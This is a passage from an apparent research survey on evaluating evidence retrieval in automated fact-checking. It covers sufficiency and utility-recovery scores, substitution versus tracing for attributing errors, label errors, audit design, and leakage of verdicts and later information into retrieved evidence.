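The researchers then built a separate rater, RINSE. It checks whether a packet of passages covers every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model classifies the whole packet as sufficient. Given a sufficient and an insufficient packet from the same example, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model. But a fact-checker needs to decide whether a single packet is enough, which is harder than ranking two.

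Most of these tests use questions, so good results may not transfer to claims. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a study of 21 model judges whose ranking changed between benchmarks. Pavlíček and colleagues avoided automatic raters by treating a packet as sufficient if it contained a complete annotated set. This method is easy to reproduce, but it again fails to count valid evidence that nobody marked.

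### From sufficiency to utility

A sufficient packet does not help if the judge cannot use it. Deka and Singh, in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, therefore measure how much of the benefit of reference evidence a system's own search provides. Their score, Bio-GRACE utility recovery, uses the probability that a judge gives to the true label in three conditions:

- *C* is the probability with the claim alone.
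- *R* is the probability with retrieved evidence.
- *G* is the probability with reference evidence.

Reference evidence changes the probability by *G* − *C*, and retrieved evidence changes it by *R* − *C*. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the benefit that retrieval recovers:

recovery = (*R* − *C*) / (*G* − *C*)

Suppose the true label is "refuted", and the judge gives it a probability of 0.4 from the claim alone, 0.3 with retrieved evidence and 0.8 with reference evidence. Recovery is (0.3 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4), or −0.25. The retrieved evidence lowered the probability of the true label by a quarter as much as the reference evidence raised it.

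The full score leaves out claims for which reference evidence does not raise the probability. It also adds a tiny constant to the denominator, limits each result to between −1 and 1, and averages the results. These invented cases show the effect:

| *C* | *R* | *G* | Recovery before limits | Value in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
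| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.92 | −15 | −1 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Not calculated | Left out |

The average over the first three claims is −0.17. Without the limits, the third claim would dominate the result because its denominator is only 0.02. Even with the limits, it affects the average more than either of the other two, although reference evidence barely helped the judge on that claim. The average excludes the fourth claim, even though retrieval improved the judge's answer.

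Subtracting *C* is the main advance over Ev²R's verdict component, which uses only the probability given the retrieved evidence. That probability can be high even when the passages are useless, if the judge can produce the answer without them.

### Results on biomedical claims

Deka and Singh tested the score on CARE-XAI, a collection of five biomedical and health datasets with 1,752 test claims. They searched PubMed once for each claim and saved the results, so every judge read the same abstracts.

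The search had a Recall@10 of 0.224, measured only on the 477 claims with a known source paper. About 94 of the 107 papers it found were for claims from one dataset, PubMedQA. For the other datasets combined, the search found roughly 3% of the known papers.

The judges were the small classifiers and label-only language models from the claim-only comparison. Reference evidence greatly raised the macro-F1 of both groups, so they could use good evidence. Retrieved abstracts, however, lowered the classifiers' score and barely changed the language models' score.

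Deka and Singh calculated utility recovery only for the classifiers (BioBERT, BioLinkBERT and PubMedBERT), each trained three times. The averages were −0.110, −0.151 and −0.204, so retrieval tended to move all three away from the true label. The results differed greatly between datasets. The last two columns of the next table give the language models' macro-F1.

| Dataset | Test claims | Utility recovery, classifiers | Known source papers in first ten results | Claim only | Retrieved abstracts |
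|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 105 | 0.676 | 89.5% | 0.118 | 0.502 |
| SciFact | 90 | 0.435 | 0% | 0.291 | 0.486 |
| HealthVer | 510 | −0.030 | 6.4% | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| HealthFC | 73 | −0.222 | 0% | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| PUBHEALTH | 974 | −0.378 | 4.8% | 0.257 | 0.224 |

PUBHEALTH includes claims that research abstracts are unlikely to address, such as the claim that a "Deep State" plot caused a train crash involving members of Congress. A language model labeled this claim "contradicted" when given no evidence, but switched to "unaddressed" when given abstracts from PubMed. That answer may be reasonable for those abstracts, but it lowers the score because the true label is "contradicted".

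The strongest argument for measuring utility comes from the SciFact results. The search found none of the recorded source papers, yet the retrieved abstracts recovered 43.5% of the benefit of reference evidence. Other papers may have reported the same findings, and a score based on matching the recorded papers would have missed their value. But a recall of exactly zero is surprising for claims drawn from published research, and mismatched paper identifiers would also produce it. Someone would need to read the abstracts to check whether they come from other papers with the same findings.

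The overall result also depends on how the score is calculated. Another version, CW-UR, was positive for all three classifiers. Deka and Singh also counted how often retrieval corrected a wrong verdict and how often it spoiled a right one. For BioBERT, it corrected 13.5% and spoiled 28.2%, a net loss of 14.7 points. PubMedBERT had a smaller net loss, 12.3 points, but the worst utility recovery. The score can therefore rank classifiers differently from a count of changed verdicts.

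### A score that depends on the judge

Utility recovery is circular because it defines good evidence as evidence that moves the judge towards the right verdict, so a poor judge can make good evidence look bad. Suppose the search returns the sentence about the five-year-old tunnel, but the judge fails to determine which structure opened first. The packet gets a low score even though it settles the claim, and it would be wrong to blame the search for the judge's reading error.

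Comparing retrieved evidence with reference evidence reduces this problem. If the search returns exactly the reference evidence, *R* equals *G* and recovery is essentially 1 whenever the claim is included, even if the judge is weak. The comparison does not help when the retrieved evidence is equally good but harder for the judge to interpret.

On HealthFC, the usefulness of the retrieved abstracts clearly depended on which model judged the claims. The classifiers had negative utility recovery, and their accuracy fell by 17.8 points with the abstracts. With the same abstracts, the language models' macro-F1 rose from 0.335 to 0.471. The size of the disagreement is uncertain because there were only 73 claims and the two results use different measures.

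Using several judges would expose such disagreements if the judges differ enough. The three classifiers in this test are similar models trained on the same data, so agreement among them is weak evidence of how a large language model would respond. Stronger judges can also make recovery values unreliable. If a model already gives the true label a probability of 0.95, reference evidence can add at most 0.05, and small random changes can produce extreme recovery values.

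Duplicated evidence may also affect the results. For 588 of the 1,752 test claims, the reference evidence exactly matched evidence elsewhere in the dataset. A classifier that saw the same text in training might be unusually confident when it appeared again, which would make retrieved evidence look worse by comparison. Removing the overlapping examples did not change Deka and Singh's main conclusions about verdict accuracy, but the overlap makes the exact recovery values less certain.

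### False evidence and uncertain labels

A packet can also move a judge towards the right verdict for a bad reason. The table compares packets for the false claim that the bridge opened before the tunnel, assuming a judge that reads correctly and accepts every passage as true.

| Packet | Complete annotated set? | Sufficient? | Effect on the probability of "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct dates, from A and B | Yes | Yes | Rises |
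| The sentence about the five-year-old tunnel | No | Yes | Rises |
| B and a false passage dating the bridge to 1961 | No | Yes | Rises |
| A and a false passage dating the tunnel to 1940 | No | Yes | Falls |

The false date of 1961 helps the judge because it still places the bridge after the tunnel. Utility recovery would reward a packet with that date as it rewards one with the correct dates. It would penalise the false date of 1940 only because that date points to the wrong verdict.

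One-sided evidence can score well in the same way. If studies disagree but the dataset's label is "supported", a packet containing only favourable studies may score higher than a balanced one. A label for conflicting evidence might reveal the omission, but CARE-XAI has none. Pairing utility with a reference-based score can help if the annotators recorded the opposing studies, but establishing whether a new passage is true still requires checking the source.

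Utility scores also need a trusted label, so they can test a system but cannot guide it on new claims. The label "not enough information" is a particular problem because passages on an unrelated subject may raise its probability, while a newly found passage that settles the claim would lower it. FEVER's volunteers later found evidence for claims with this label, and a search that found the same evidence could have received a negative score for it.

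Human ratings would avoid dependence on one model, but people may disagree about usefulness too. In Deka and Singh's study, two biotechnology students rated 100 pieces of evidence written by language models, and their agreement on usefulness was only 0.155 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so this score is not directly comparable with the 0.81 that Atanasova and colleagues reported for sufficiency. Still, whether a text is enough to settle a claim is a more specific question than whether it is useful, and raters can probably answer it more consistently.

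## What substitution and tracing can prove about the source of an error

Knowing whether a packet was sufficient does not prove whether the judge or the search caused a wrong verdict. When a passage is missing, its absence may not be the reason for the error, and supplying it may not correct the verdict. Researchers who disagree about where errors arise disagree partly about what counts as proof.

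### Interventions and traces

Researchers trace a run by examining it after it has finished, as Pavlíček and colleagues did to find where reference evidence first went missing. In an intervention, they replace the output of one stage, rerun the later stages and see whether the verdict changes. Gold-evidence substitution is an intervention on the packet.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes interventions on a system that writes image captions. Crowdworkers corrected the output of one component, such as the list of objects detected in a picture, and the researchers fed the correction back into the system. The researchers warn that components depend on each other in ways that make it hard to assign blame for an error.

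*CausalFlow* (2026) defines a step in a language-model agent's run as responsible for a failure if replacing that step and rerunning the later ones leads to success. By this definition, an error can have several responsible steps or none. Suppose the judge has both dates for the bridge claim but fails to link "the Callow crossing" to the tunnel. Either a more plainly worded passage or a better judge would correct the verdict, so retrieval and judging are both responsible. If instead the search misses the tunnel's date and the judge would also have confused the order of the dates, fixing only one of these steps would not correct the verdict, so neither is responsible.

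A trace assigns each error to one stage, so it hides these cases. It also cannot show that the missing evidence affected the verdict, and Pavlíček and colleagues say that their categories locate gaps, not proven causes. In the full AVeriTeC collections, 60 claims had at least one cited page missing from the archive, but the system still judged 23 of them correctly. On FEVER, keyword search delivered complete evidence for 11 fewer claims than hybrid search, but the system judged 66% of all claims correctly with keyword search and 62% with hybrid search. That difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the drop that the missing evidence would suggest.

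Sorting errors by hand has a similar weakness. Retrieval failures were the largest group of errors that Dixit and Pandey classified, but substituting reference documents removed only about one in seven FEVER errors.

### Diagnosing faults with a known source

To check whether a diagnosis is right, researchers need errors whose source they already know. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) created such errors by altering a question-answering agent's search results at one step and letting the agent continue. Each question required the agent to find three facts in sequence. The researchers removed all the results, replaced them with irrelevant documents, or added false or outdated information.

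The agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, still answered correctly in more than 80% of the damaged runs, so a faulty step often does not cause a wrong answer. The table shows how often three methods, all with access to the correct answer, identified the damaged step in the 100 runs that failed.

| Method | Step 1 damaged (43 runs) | Step 2 damaged (36 runs) | Step 3 damaged (21 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
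| Choose the earliest step whose passages lack the answer | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a language model to read the record of the run | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Repair one search and keep the other steps unchanged | 51% | 25% | 48% |

The method in the top row works much like a trace. Its 91% is misleading because it chose step 1 in 96 of the 100 failures. Early passages in a chain seldom contain the final answer, even when the search works. A trace that uses annotated evidence for each step would avoid this flaw.

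Repairing a search did not reliably reveal the source of an error either, even though it is an intervention. Later steps may already contain the consequences of an early fault, so repairing only that early step may leave the answer wrong.

Rerunning the later steps creates a different problem, because it can place the fault too early. In another test, Pothuru and colleagues altered one fact in the retrieved passages. In 51 failures where the fault was at step 2, repairing a search and keeping the later steps identified the faulty step 59% of the time, while letting the agent redo the later steps identified it only 14% of the time. Both methods tried step 1 first and stopped as soon as the answer was right. Restarting from step 1 also replaces the altered passage at step 2, so the answer can become right before the method tries step 2. A successful rerun therefore shows only that the fault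 lay at the replaced step or after it.

These figures may differ for fact-checking. The study also lacked a control for runs that would have failed without any damage.

### Splitting accuracy by sufficiency

Let *S* mean that sufficient evidence reached the judge. For claims that evidence can settle, accuracy is

P(*S*) × P(correct | *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(correct | not *S*).

Here P(*S*) is the share of claims with a sufficient packet, and P(correct | *S*) is the judge's accuracy on those claims. The other two terms cover claims with insufficient packets, where the judge may still be right through memory, wording or luck. Claims labelled "not enough information" need a separate count, because no packet can be sufficient for them.

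Suppose 60 of 100 claims have sufficient packets, and the judge is right on 85% of those and 45% of the other 40. Its accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.69.

Perfect retrieval would raise accuracy to 0.85, but only if the judge did as well on the 40 newly covered claims as on the original 60. A judge that made no mistakes on sufficient packets would raise accuracy to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.78. Separately, these repairs would gain 16 and 9 points, or 25 in total, but together they would gain 31. The extra six points come from claims where the search missed the evidence and the judge would have misread it.

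The credit each repair receives therefore depends on the order:

| Order of repairs | Gain from perfect retrieval | Gain from perfect judging |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval first | 16 points | 15 points |
| Judging first | 22 points | 9 points |

When a study adds repairs one after another, the measured gain from each can depend on the order. *DocScope* (2026) gave models the right pages of a long document, then the right regions of those pages, and finally the facts in those regions. It identified fact extraction as the main bottleneck, but it measured the gain from supplying facts when the models already had the right pages and regions.

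A trace of the same 31 errors would attribute 22 to missing evidence and nine to judging. But perfect retrieval alone would correct only 16, because the judge would still get six of those 22 claims wrong when given the missing evidence.

Whether perfect retrieval or perfect judging adds more also depends on the starting point. Perfect retrieval adds P(not *S*) × [P(correct | *S*) − P(correct | not *S*)], and perfect judging adds P(*S*) × [1 − P(correct | *S*)]. Each row below the first changes one number in the example.

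| Change to the example | Starting accuracy | Gain from perfect retrieval | Gain from perfect judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 16 | 9 |
| 90% of packets are sufficient | 81% | 4 | 13.5 |
| The judge is right on 80% of claims with insufficient packets | 83% | 2 | 9 |
| The judge always abstains on insufficient packets | 51% | 34 | 9 |
| The judge would be right on only 65% of the newly covered claims | 69% | 8 | 9 |

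With the original judge, perfect retrieval adds more than perfect judging when fewer than about 73% of packets are sufficient, and less when the share is higher. This explains much of the difference between the small and full stores in the tracing study, since nearly every packet in the small stores was complete.

Retrieval looks like a severe bottleneck with a judge that follows instructions and abstains without evidence, but unimportant with one that can answer many claims from memory, even though the first judge does no worse when the evidence packet is sufficient.

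The last row is probably the most realistic correction to the simple calculation. Evidence is harder to find for claims that need several passages, and the judge has to combine more facts to assess them. Even with perfect retrieval, the judge may therefore be less accurate on these claims than on those the search already covers.

### What else changes with the evidence

Substitution is meant to change only whether the judge has the evidence, but it usually changes the form of the evidence too. For AVeriTeC, Usmanova and colleagues joined the annotators' questions and answers into a single text for each claim. These answers may state the conclusion, so that the judge doesn't have to compare dates, for example: "Did the bridge open first? No, the tunnel opened five years earlier." Some of the resulting gain comes from making the judge's task easier, not from adding missing facts. Using the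 original passages from the cited pages would avoid this.

Reference evidence is also shorter and cleaner than most web text, so replacing a retrieved packet with it removes distracting passages as well as supplying missing facts. Researchers can separate the two effects by also testing a mixed packet, in which the reference passages replace only the lowest-ranked retrieved passages. Suppose a judge gets 50 of 100 claims right with retrieved evidence, 60 with the mixed packet and 68 with reference evidence alone. Supplying the evidence added ten correct verdicts, and removing the remaining distractions added eight more.

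Valid evidence that annotators did not record affects traces more than substitution. If the search returns the sentence about the five-year-old tunnel and the judge answers correctly, a trace marks the evidence as missing, but substitution has no error to correct. Counting such packets as insufficient also raises P(correct | not *S*), which makes the judge appear to succeed without evidence. A claim-only run can help show whether the judge used the unrecorded passage or its memory, because a judge that relied on the passage may fail without it.

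### When the label is wrong

Neither tracing nor substitution can detect a wrong label, which can make a correct verdict look like an error. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the 40 errors that Usmanova and colleagues sampled, and both marked 38% as annotation mistakes or debatable.

In one debatable case, the claim was that a protein "regulates" inflammation, while the abstract used "modulates". In a case classed as an annotation mistake, the label was "conflicting evidence", but the evidence gave only one side and the judge had answered "refuted".

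The 38% is a rough figure because it comes from 40 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 24% to 53%. The two models agreed on 72% of the cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, but they may make the same mistakes because the same company developed both. A human check would be more convincing.

Researchers also cannot simply subtract these cases from the error rate, because some verdicts counted as correct may match wrong labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an image-recognition study, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the researchers accepted additional correct labels and kept the original ones. In a comparison where they also withdrew credit for labels naming things absent from the image, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost it for 13% of its former successes.

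Label errors can also change which fact-checking model looks best. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compared ten models before and after correcting labels and removing ambiguous examples. Four models with similar scores changed places in the ranking.

Wrong labels may inflate the judge's share of the errors in an audit. If sufficient evidence contradicts the label, a careful judge will disagree with the label, and the audit will count the disagreement as a judging error. Suppose three of the nine judging errors in the invented example were correct verdicts. Accuracy on sufficient packets would rise from 85% to 90%. The gain from perfect judging would fall from nine points to six, and the gain from perfect retrieval would rise from 16 to 18 if the judge did equally well on the newly covered claims.

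### Designing an audit

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by saving what the system already produces. They run the search once for each claim and cache the results, so that every judge reads the same passages. They also save the candidate pool, the packet and the judge's full reply. Then they change one stage at a time and keep the claims, prompt and packet size the same. To measure how two repairs interact, they need four runs, in which an ordinary judge and a better judge each read the retrieved evidence in one run and the reference evidence in another.

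Saved packets show whether a change to the search could have affected the verdict. In the small stores that Pavlíček and colleagues used, the adaptive gate and the question ledger together changed the correctness of 22 verdicts compared with a single search. For 21 of them, the judge received exactly the same request as in the single search, so those changes came from variation between runs rather than any change in the evidence.

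Rerunning the original system shows how large this variation is. In the tracing study, some of it may have come from the server, which reloaded the model about a hundred times an hour. In the first run on the full stores, the judge received the same request with the gate as in the single search for 245 claims, yet five of the verdicts differed in correctness. When one loaded copy of the model handled every call, only one verdict differed in correctness among 248 such claims. The researchers did not isolate the cause, but the comparison shows why an audit should keep the hardware and server settings the same.

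An audit also needs the verdict before and after any automatic checks. In the full stores, the validation rules changed 37 verdicts to "not enough information". Twenty of those had been correct, and only six became correct. An auditor who saw only the final verdicts would have blamed the judge for 20 errors that the rules had introduced.

Comparisons should be paired, because both versions of a system judge the same claims. McNemar's test uses only the claims on which one version is right and the other wrong. With one loaded copy of the model, the gate corrected seven verdicts and introduced one error. If the gate made no difference, each of these eight changes would be equally likely to be a correction or an error. The chance of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (1 + 8)/256, or about 0.07.

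Small studies can therefore miss useful improvements. If ten claims change, they must split at least nine to one to reach the usual 5% threshold, which is a net gain of eight percentage points in a set of 100 claims. Related claims further reduce the independent evidence. The 100 FEVER claims in the tracing study came from only 43 families of similar claims, so Pavlíček and colleagues resampled whole families to calculate their intervals.

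### Four judges reading the same sentences

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) used a frozen cache to compare judges. It used 448 claims from SciFact and 1,587 from CliniFact, a dataset of claims about clinical research. Each claim came with one source document. The study used a hybrid search to choose five sentences from that document and saved them for all the judges.

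Three of the four judges were small language models, and the fourth was a version of the DeBERTa classifier trained for natural language inference. The researchers also tested a cautious rule that accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if DeBERTa and the language model agree, and otherwise returns "not enough information".

| Judge | Macro-F1 alone | Macro-F1 with the agreement rule | Wrong verdicts corrected by the rule | Right verdicts lost to the rule |
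|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.739 | 11 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.720 | 0.673 | 29 | 145 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.639 | 0.599 | 77 | 178 |
| DeBERTa | 0.316 | | | |

Differences in retrieval cannot explain these gaps, because all four judges had the same sentences. Whether Llama or Qwen3 ranks higher still depends on the measure. Llama had slightly higher accuracy (81.1% against 80.8%) but lower macro-F1, mainly because it found only 39% of the refuted claims, while Qwen3 found 80%.

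DeBERTa's low score mostly reflects how the researchers combined its outputs. DeBERTa scored each sentence separately, giving probabilities for support, contradiction and neither. The program then dropped "neither" and compared only the other two. If a set of sentences had 1.65% support, 1.35% contradiction and 97% neither, the support share would be 1.65/(1.65 + 1.35), or 0.55. The program would return "supported" because 0.55 is above the threshold of 0.52.

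As a result, DeBERTa gave a decisive verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims labelled "not enough information". In 61.5% of those errors, more than 90% of its weighted probability was on "neither". Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues had chosen the combination method and threshold using 166 SciFact claims that were all supported or refuted, so their tuning could not reveal the problem. On the SciFact claims in the main test, DeBERTa's accuracy was 74.3%, within the language models' range of 70% to 78%. Saving DeBERTa's separate probabilities made it possible to distinguish errors caused by the combination rule from errors in the model's own classifications.

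The agreement rule hurt performance for a related reason. It abstained whenever DeBERTa and Qwen3 disagreed, and they agreed on only 30.8% of claims. They were right on 91.2% of the claims they agreed on, but the rule discarded too many correct verdicts for that accuracy to make up the loss.

The labels limit how far the comparison between judges generalises. Every refuted claim came from SciFact, and every claim labelled "not enough information" came from CliniFact. Differences between the datasets could therefore look like differences in how well the judges handle each label.

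The frozen cache also leaves P(*S*) unknown. The five sentences included at least one annotated sentence for 94.0% of the 166 SciFact claims used for tuning, but the researchers did not report a comparable figure for CliniFact. Without it, the results can rank the judges on these packets but not show how many of their errors a better search would prevent.

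## Source reliability, dates and leaked verdicts

Even a sufficient packet can be poor evidence. Suppose a search for the bridge claim returns this passage from a fact-checking website: "The tunnel opened in 1929 and the bridge in 1934, so we rate this claim false." The passage contains both facts in the reference, settles the claim and moves a judge towards "refuted", so it would score well for content, sufficiency and utility, although the system has only found someone else's answer. The scores would be the same if the passage appeared long after the claim, came from a website that publishes made-up stories or was copied from another passage in the packet.

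### Evidence that repeats the verdict

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, set two requirements for realistic evidence. It must be enough to justify the verdict, and it must not contain leaked information, which is information that existed only after someone had checked the claim.

These requirements often conflict, because false claims tend to spread where nobody has published anything to contradict them. For example, one claim was that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Before fact-checkers addressed it, probably nobody had written that vaccine production spares sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it relied on a false assumption about an ingredient taken from sharks.

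Glockner and colleagues examined how the websites PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 claims. In 49 cases, the refutation depended on knowing the source or reasoning behind the claim, information that a search based on the claim's wording may not find. In only 20 cases, the fact-checkers had evidence that directly contradicted the claim.

The researchers then measured leakage in MultiFC, a dataset of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google results as evidence. A program searched the evidence for addresses of fact-checking sites and for phrases that reveal a verdict. It flagged about 70% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. The researchers read the evidence for 100 flagged claims and confirmed a leak in 97. They also found leaks in 32 of 100 unflagged claims. These checks suggest that about 77% of the claims had leaked evidence. Only 15 of the 100 unflagged claims had any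 refuting evidence that was not leaked.

Leaks greatly affected accuracy. On PolitiFact claims, a classifier that read the claim and the evidence was right 59.3% of the time when the program had flagged a leak and 25.9% when it had not. A classifier that read only the evidence scored 59.2% and 23.0%. This helps explain why Hansen and colleagues could predict verdicts from search snippets alone. The flagged and unflagged claims have different mixes of labels, but leaks still affected accuracy when Glockner and colleagues tested the same claims with leaked and unleaked evidence.

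Existing fact-checks are still useful when a claim circulates again, and Glockner and colleagues recommend using them for that purpose. These fact-checks are a problem only in tests of whether a system can check a new claim.

### Removing leaked evidence

Researchers have three main ways to keep verdicts out of the evidence, and each leaves a gap.

| Remedy | What it removes | What can still get through |
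|---|---|---|
| Block fact-checking sites | The fact-check itself | News articles that quote it |
| Set a date limit | Pages published after the claim | Earlier fact-checks of the same claim |
| Delete sentences that state the verdict | The conclusion | The facts the fact-checker chose in order to reach it |

*Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested site blocking and date limits on political claims that PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. With an unrestricted web search, the system was right on 98 of 200 test claims. Blocking fact-checking sites reduced this to 67, and so did a date limit alone. The equal scores are probably a coincidence, since on another 200 claims the date limit lowered accuracy less than site blocking did. A date limit also removes legitimate evidence, such as new statistics, so leaked verdicts may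 not explain the whole drop.

One of their examples shows why blocking fact-checking sites is not enough. A speaker claimed in October 2016 that emergency-room visits had spiked after San Francisco banned plastic grocery bags. The search returned a newspaper article from the following month that cited PolitiFact and rated the claim "Mostly False". The newspaper was not on the list of blocked sites, but a date limit would have excluded the article.

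Later work combines the two remedies. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which introduced the dataset QuanTemp++, blocks more than 150 fact-checking domains and limits its searches to pages dated before the claim. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, apply both remedies when their system searches and again when it opens a page. They also reject pages without a recoverable date, which prevents some leaks but discards any valid evidence on those pages.

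*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) used the third remedy. The evidence for each claim was its fact-checking article, from which a language model had removed sentences that stated or strongly implied the verdict. Shah tested two small language models on 190 claims in each of four languages, and also translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English. The table gives accuracy in percent.

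| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0 | 58.4 |
| German | 70.5 | 63.7 |
| Greek | 24.7 | 46.8 |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2 | 51.1 |
| Romanian | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5 | 42.6 |

Good evidence helped these judges much less when the claim was in Greek or Romanian than in English. For Llama, translation closed about 70% of the gap for Greek and about half of it for Romanian. Some of the remaining gap may exist because each language has a different set of claims.

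The exact percentages are doubtful. The data contain no supported claims, and Shah writes that only refuted claims counted towards accuracy. But Llama's German score equals 134 out of 190, although only 109 of the German claims are refuted. If the score is the share of "refuted" answers, a judge could reach 100% by always answering "refuted".

Even without the verdict, the article differs from the evidence available for a new claim, because a journalist had already found the relevant facts and arranged them as a refutation. Shah's experiment therefore tests how well a judge reads evidence, but not whether a search could have found that evidence before the fact-check existed.

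### Evidence published after the claim

Evidence that doesn't repeat a fact-check can still date from after the claim. For example, an election result settles a claim about who will win, but nobody could have cited it during the campaign.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to exclude such evidence from AVeriTeC. Their annotators used a search tool that showed only pages published before the claim, and could not cite the fact-check they were reconstructing. The researchers describe this protection as approximate, for several reasons:

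- If annotators could not find the date of the claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later.
- The tool relied on Google's estimates of publication dates, which are sometimes wrong.
- About 6% of answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had already checked the same claim. A date limit cannot exclude these.

Lu and Setiawan tried to date AVeriTeC's evidence from web addresses and information on the pages. They found a reliable kind of date for only 2,232 of 5,565 answers, and 419 of those dates (19%) were later than the claim. They did not check a sample of the dates by hand.

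They then measured how much the date of the evidence mattered. Qwen3-14B judged each claim twice, once with only the evidence they could date to the day of the claim or earlier, and once with up to five passages from all the evidence. The gains in the table come from unrounded accuracies.

| AVeriTeC claims | Number | Early evidence only | All evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With some early evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 points |
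| With no early evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 points |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 points |

The 6.3-point gain overstates the effect of hindsight. For more than half of the claims, the model had no evidence under the date limit, so the comparison partly measures the value of having any evidence. For claims where it had some evidence under the limit, the gain was 3.1 points. Lu and Setiawan treat 3.1 points as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because their date rule also removed old pages that they could not date.

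On QuanTemp++, the same comparison showed a difference of only 0.05 points. In that dataset, 4% of the evidence was dated after the claim, and for 70% of claims the model received the same passages either way.

A page's publication date can be misleading. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested date filters with questions from a forecasting website. They set the filter to the day each question opened, retrieved about 100 pages per question, and used a language model to check the pages for information from after that day.

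| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Later information got in through several routes. Some sites had updated old pages, including a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. A list of related stories in a 2016 article mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Even an omission could reveal later information, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

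These leaks improved the forecasts. El Lahib and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Their model scored 0.242 when given pages that contained no later information and 0.108 when given pages that contained strong clues or the answer.

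A fact-checker that reads only a few pages would see fewer leaks, and many claims are about past events that later news does not affect. But the result weakens the reassuring finding on QuanTemp++, which used the same kind of Google filter. Lu and Setiawan dated the QuanTemp++ evidence mainly from web addresses and search snippets, so they could have missed old pages with new content.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend storing copies of web pages with the date of capture, so that later edits cannot change the evidence, but they did not test this. Stored copies would also make experiments easier to repeat. When Chen and colleagues ran the same searches two months apart, only 30% of the results overlapped, although verdict accuracy changed little.

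The correct verdict can also change over time. Glockner and colleagues found that five of the 100 unflagged MultiFC claims had become true after they were made. *DEFAME* (2024) gives the example "Oreos have a new Lady Gaga-themed cookie", which cannot stay true for long. It proposes adding dates to claims and verdicts, leaving out claims that depend heavily on time, or checking that old verdicts still hold.

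In other cases, only the available evidence changes. Lu and Setiawan point out that Facebook removed posts saying that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, then allowed them again in May 2021 as the idea began to receive serious attention. A test of what a system could have known when the claim appeared needs a date limit on its evidence, but a reader who asks about the claim today should get the latest evidence.

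### Checking the source

Old evidence that does not leak the verdict may still be false, and a judge often cannot tell this from the text. In another of Shah's tests, a program changed important details in the article's sentences that were most similar to the claim. Llama's accuracy on the English claims fell from 80.0% to 16.8% under the heaviest changes. If an altered article no longer contradicted the claim, it was reasonable for the judge to abandon the verdict "refuted". The judge would have needed information from outside the article to know that the article was wrong.

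A media background check supplies some of that information. It describes an outlet's history, owners, funding, political leaning and record of accuracy, with links to supporting evidence. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) includes an example for Rebel News. The example lists the outlet's founders, its funding sources (advertising, subscriptions and donations) and stories that failed fact-checks.

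MEDIAREF is a collection of 21,921 web documents for writing such checks on 200 outlets. Nichols and colleagues searched for each outlet's funding, ownership, endorsements, bias and general background, and added pages cited in existing checks by Media Bias/Fact Check, a US organisation whose volunteers assess news outlets. Those checks serve as the reference, so the researchers tried to exclude pages that repeat them, much as fact-checking researchers block published verdicts.

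A language model first drafts a check of the outlet from memory. BM25 then searches the store, another model extracts relevant passages, and the first model revises the draft after each one. Fact recall is the share of facts in the reference that the new check supports, and the error rate is the share it contradicts.

| Model | Fact recall, memory only | Fact recall, with MEDIAREF | Error rate, memory only | Error rate, with MEDIAREF |
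|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.3% | 29.9% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.8% | 27.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.1% | 27.5% | 10.5% | 10.4% |

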